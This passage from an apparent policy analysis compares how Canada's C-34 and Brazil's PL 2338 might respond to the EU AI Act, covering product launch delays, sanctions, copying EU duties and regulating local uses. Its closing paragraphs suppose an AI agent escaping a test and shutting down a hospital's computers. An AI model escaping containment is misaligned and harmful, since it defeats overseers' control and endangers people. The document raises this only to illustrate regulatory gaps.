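| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's data protection authority was waiting for information |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
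| Meta's Llama vision models | September 2024 | Licence excludes people and companies based in the EU | Meta called EU regulation unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no specific law |

These cases don't show that the AI Act keeps products out, because all of them began before its duties for general-purpose models applied. The stated reasons mostly concern data protection or competition law. For example, Apple let Europeans use Apple Intelligence on Macs in 2024 but not on iPhones, and the Digital Markets Act's rules covered the iPhone but not the Mac.

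OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU and the United States on the same day in August 2025, five days after the model duties began. That is only one launch, and the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. It is harder to tell what has happened since enforcement started. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked in September 2026 which model versions were available in the EU.

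The delays also show a limit of the Brussels effect. Meta could treat the EU differently from the rest of the world by adding a sentence to a licence, without training a different model. But most of these products reached Europe within a year or two, because the companies wanted its users. A country with a tenth of the EU's population couldn't count on companies eventually releasing their products there.

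### How Canada and Brazil compare with the EU

| | Canada | Brazil | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | About 41 million people; economy of about US$2.2 trillion | About 213 million people; economy of about US$2.2 trillion | About 450 million people; economy of about US$19 trillion |
| Regulator | C-34's commission doesn't exist yet and may need 12 to 18 months or more after the bill passes | The data protection authority is already at work and would coordinate AI regulators under PL 2338 | The AI Office has enforced the model rules since August 2026; its evaluation unit had 36 staff |
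| What makes the law apply | C-34: a chatbot that the public in Canada can reach, above a user threshold or designated as risky | PL 2338: a system on the market, with no clause on foreign companies | A model or system on the EU market, or a system's output used there |
| Sanctions | C-34: penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater; higher fines for offences; no power to block a service | PL 2338: up to 2% of Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per violation; suspension. Courts can block services | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
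| Exports to the United States | 76% of goods exports, worth 19% of GDP | 12% of goods exports, worth 2% of GDP | 21% of goods exports outside the EU, worth 3% of GDP |

Canada's maximum penalty is as severe as the EU's, but its economy is about a ninth the size of the EU's and much more exposed to American retaliation. A provider that risks 3% of its global revenue in both places has far more reason to accept the risk in Europe. PL 2338 doesn't allow Brazil to impose fines on that scale, but Brazilian courts can cut a chatbot off from one of the world's largest groups of users, and the country has an experienced regulator.

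Neither Canada nor Brazil meets Bradford's conditions well enough to set the world's AI rules, but each can choose how to respond to the EU's.

### Copying the EU's duties

A smaller country could require what the EU already requires. The best argument for this is that it would add little cost, because most of the cost of such a duty is in doing the work once. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Californian company spends $2 million on testing a model and writing the report for Brussels. If Canada accepted the same report, the company might spend another $50,000 on lawyers and translation. If Canada insisted on its own tests and format, the company might spend ten times that and would have more reason to stay away.

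Complying with the EU AI Act would satisfy another country's law only if that law copied the Act closely, and Brazil's PL 2338 doesn't. It borrows the EU's sorting of AI systems by risk, its category of general-purpose models with systemic risk and its research exemption, but leaves out the compute threshold and the rule on output. It also adds a duty to pay for training material, which has no equivalent in the AI Act. A provider therefore couldn't satisfy Brazil by submitting the documents it prepared for the EU, and paying for training material could cost far more than preparing those documents.

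The main weakness of copying the EU AI Act is that the EU keeps changing it. Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill in December 2024, and the EU has since postponed or amended several of the rules that inspired it. Canada's government similarly amended AIDA in 2023 to match the EU act while that act was still a draft, and has since given up the attempt.

A country could reduce the problem by copying less of the EU law and instead requiring a provider to send its regulator whatever documents it is then giving the AI Office. The law would stay up to date without amendment, but Canada or Brazil would be letting the EU decide what providers must submit. The regulator would also need staff who could understand the documents.

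### Relying on the spillover

Doing nothing about frontier models has even fewer drawbacks. If the AI Office makes OpenAI contain its agents better, OpenAI will make the change in its own facilities, which will protect computers in Canada as well as in Germany. Canada benefits without building a testing laboratory, provoking the United States or risking access to a product.

This is close to what Canada does now. C-34 regulates chatbots in public use and leaves the testing of frontier models to others. Canada has also sought an international solution by proposing a Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reports that an open letter from November asks the EU to back the board.

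The main weakness is that Canada has no say in what the EU does. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks to the EU. A model that made it much easier to commit fraud through Pix, Brazil's payment system, might cause little trouble in Europe, so the AI Office would have no strong reason to act. The Commission could also settle with a provider on terms that help only Europeans, or postpone a rule that another country was counting on, as it did with the rules for high-risk systems.

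The AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The notice doesn't limit the channel to EU companies, so a Winnipeg firm that sells its software in Germany could presumably use it. Because the channel is for companies, an individual user, such as a teenager who got dangerous advice from a model, couldn't use it.

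### Regulating only local uses

A country could also regulate the clinics, banks and public chatbots that use models, rather than the models themselves. The best argument for this is that a regulator could enforce the rules without help from an American court. The rules can also fit local needs, such as referring a suicidal teenager in Winnipeg to a Canadian crisis line, which EU rules will not do. Canada has moved in this direction since AIDA failed to pass, although C-34 also covers foreign companies that run their own chatbots. Brazil's consumer code and data protection law already regulate much of this use.

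This approach works badly when the fault lies in the model. The Recife clinic can't find out whether the model has learned to treat one group of patients worse, or retrain it if it has. EU law helps a little because it requires providers to prepare information for companies that build on their models. A Brazilian customer could ask for the same information, and a provider would find it hard to explain why it was available to a clinic in Lisbon but not to one in Recife.

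Powers over local uses of a model don't help when the harm involves no local use. An agent that escapes from a test in California can attack an organisation that has never bought the model or heard of it. If the agent shut down a hospital's computers in Winnipeg and nobody in Canada had been using the model, a Canadian regulator with powers only over local uses could not act.
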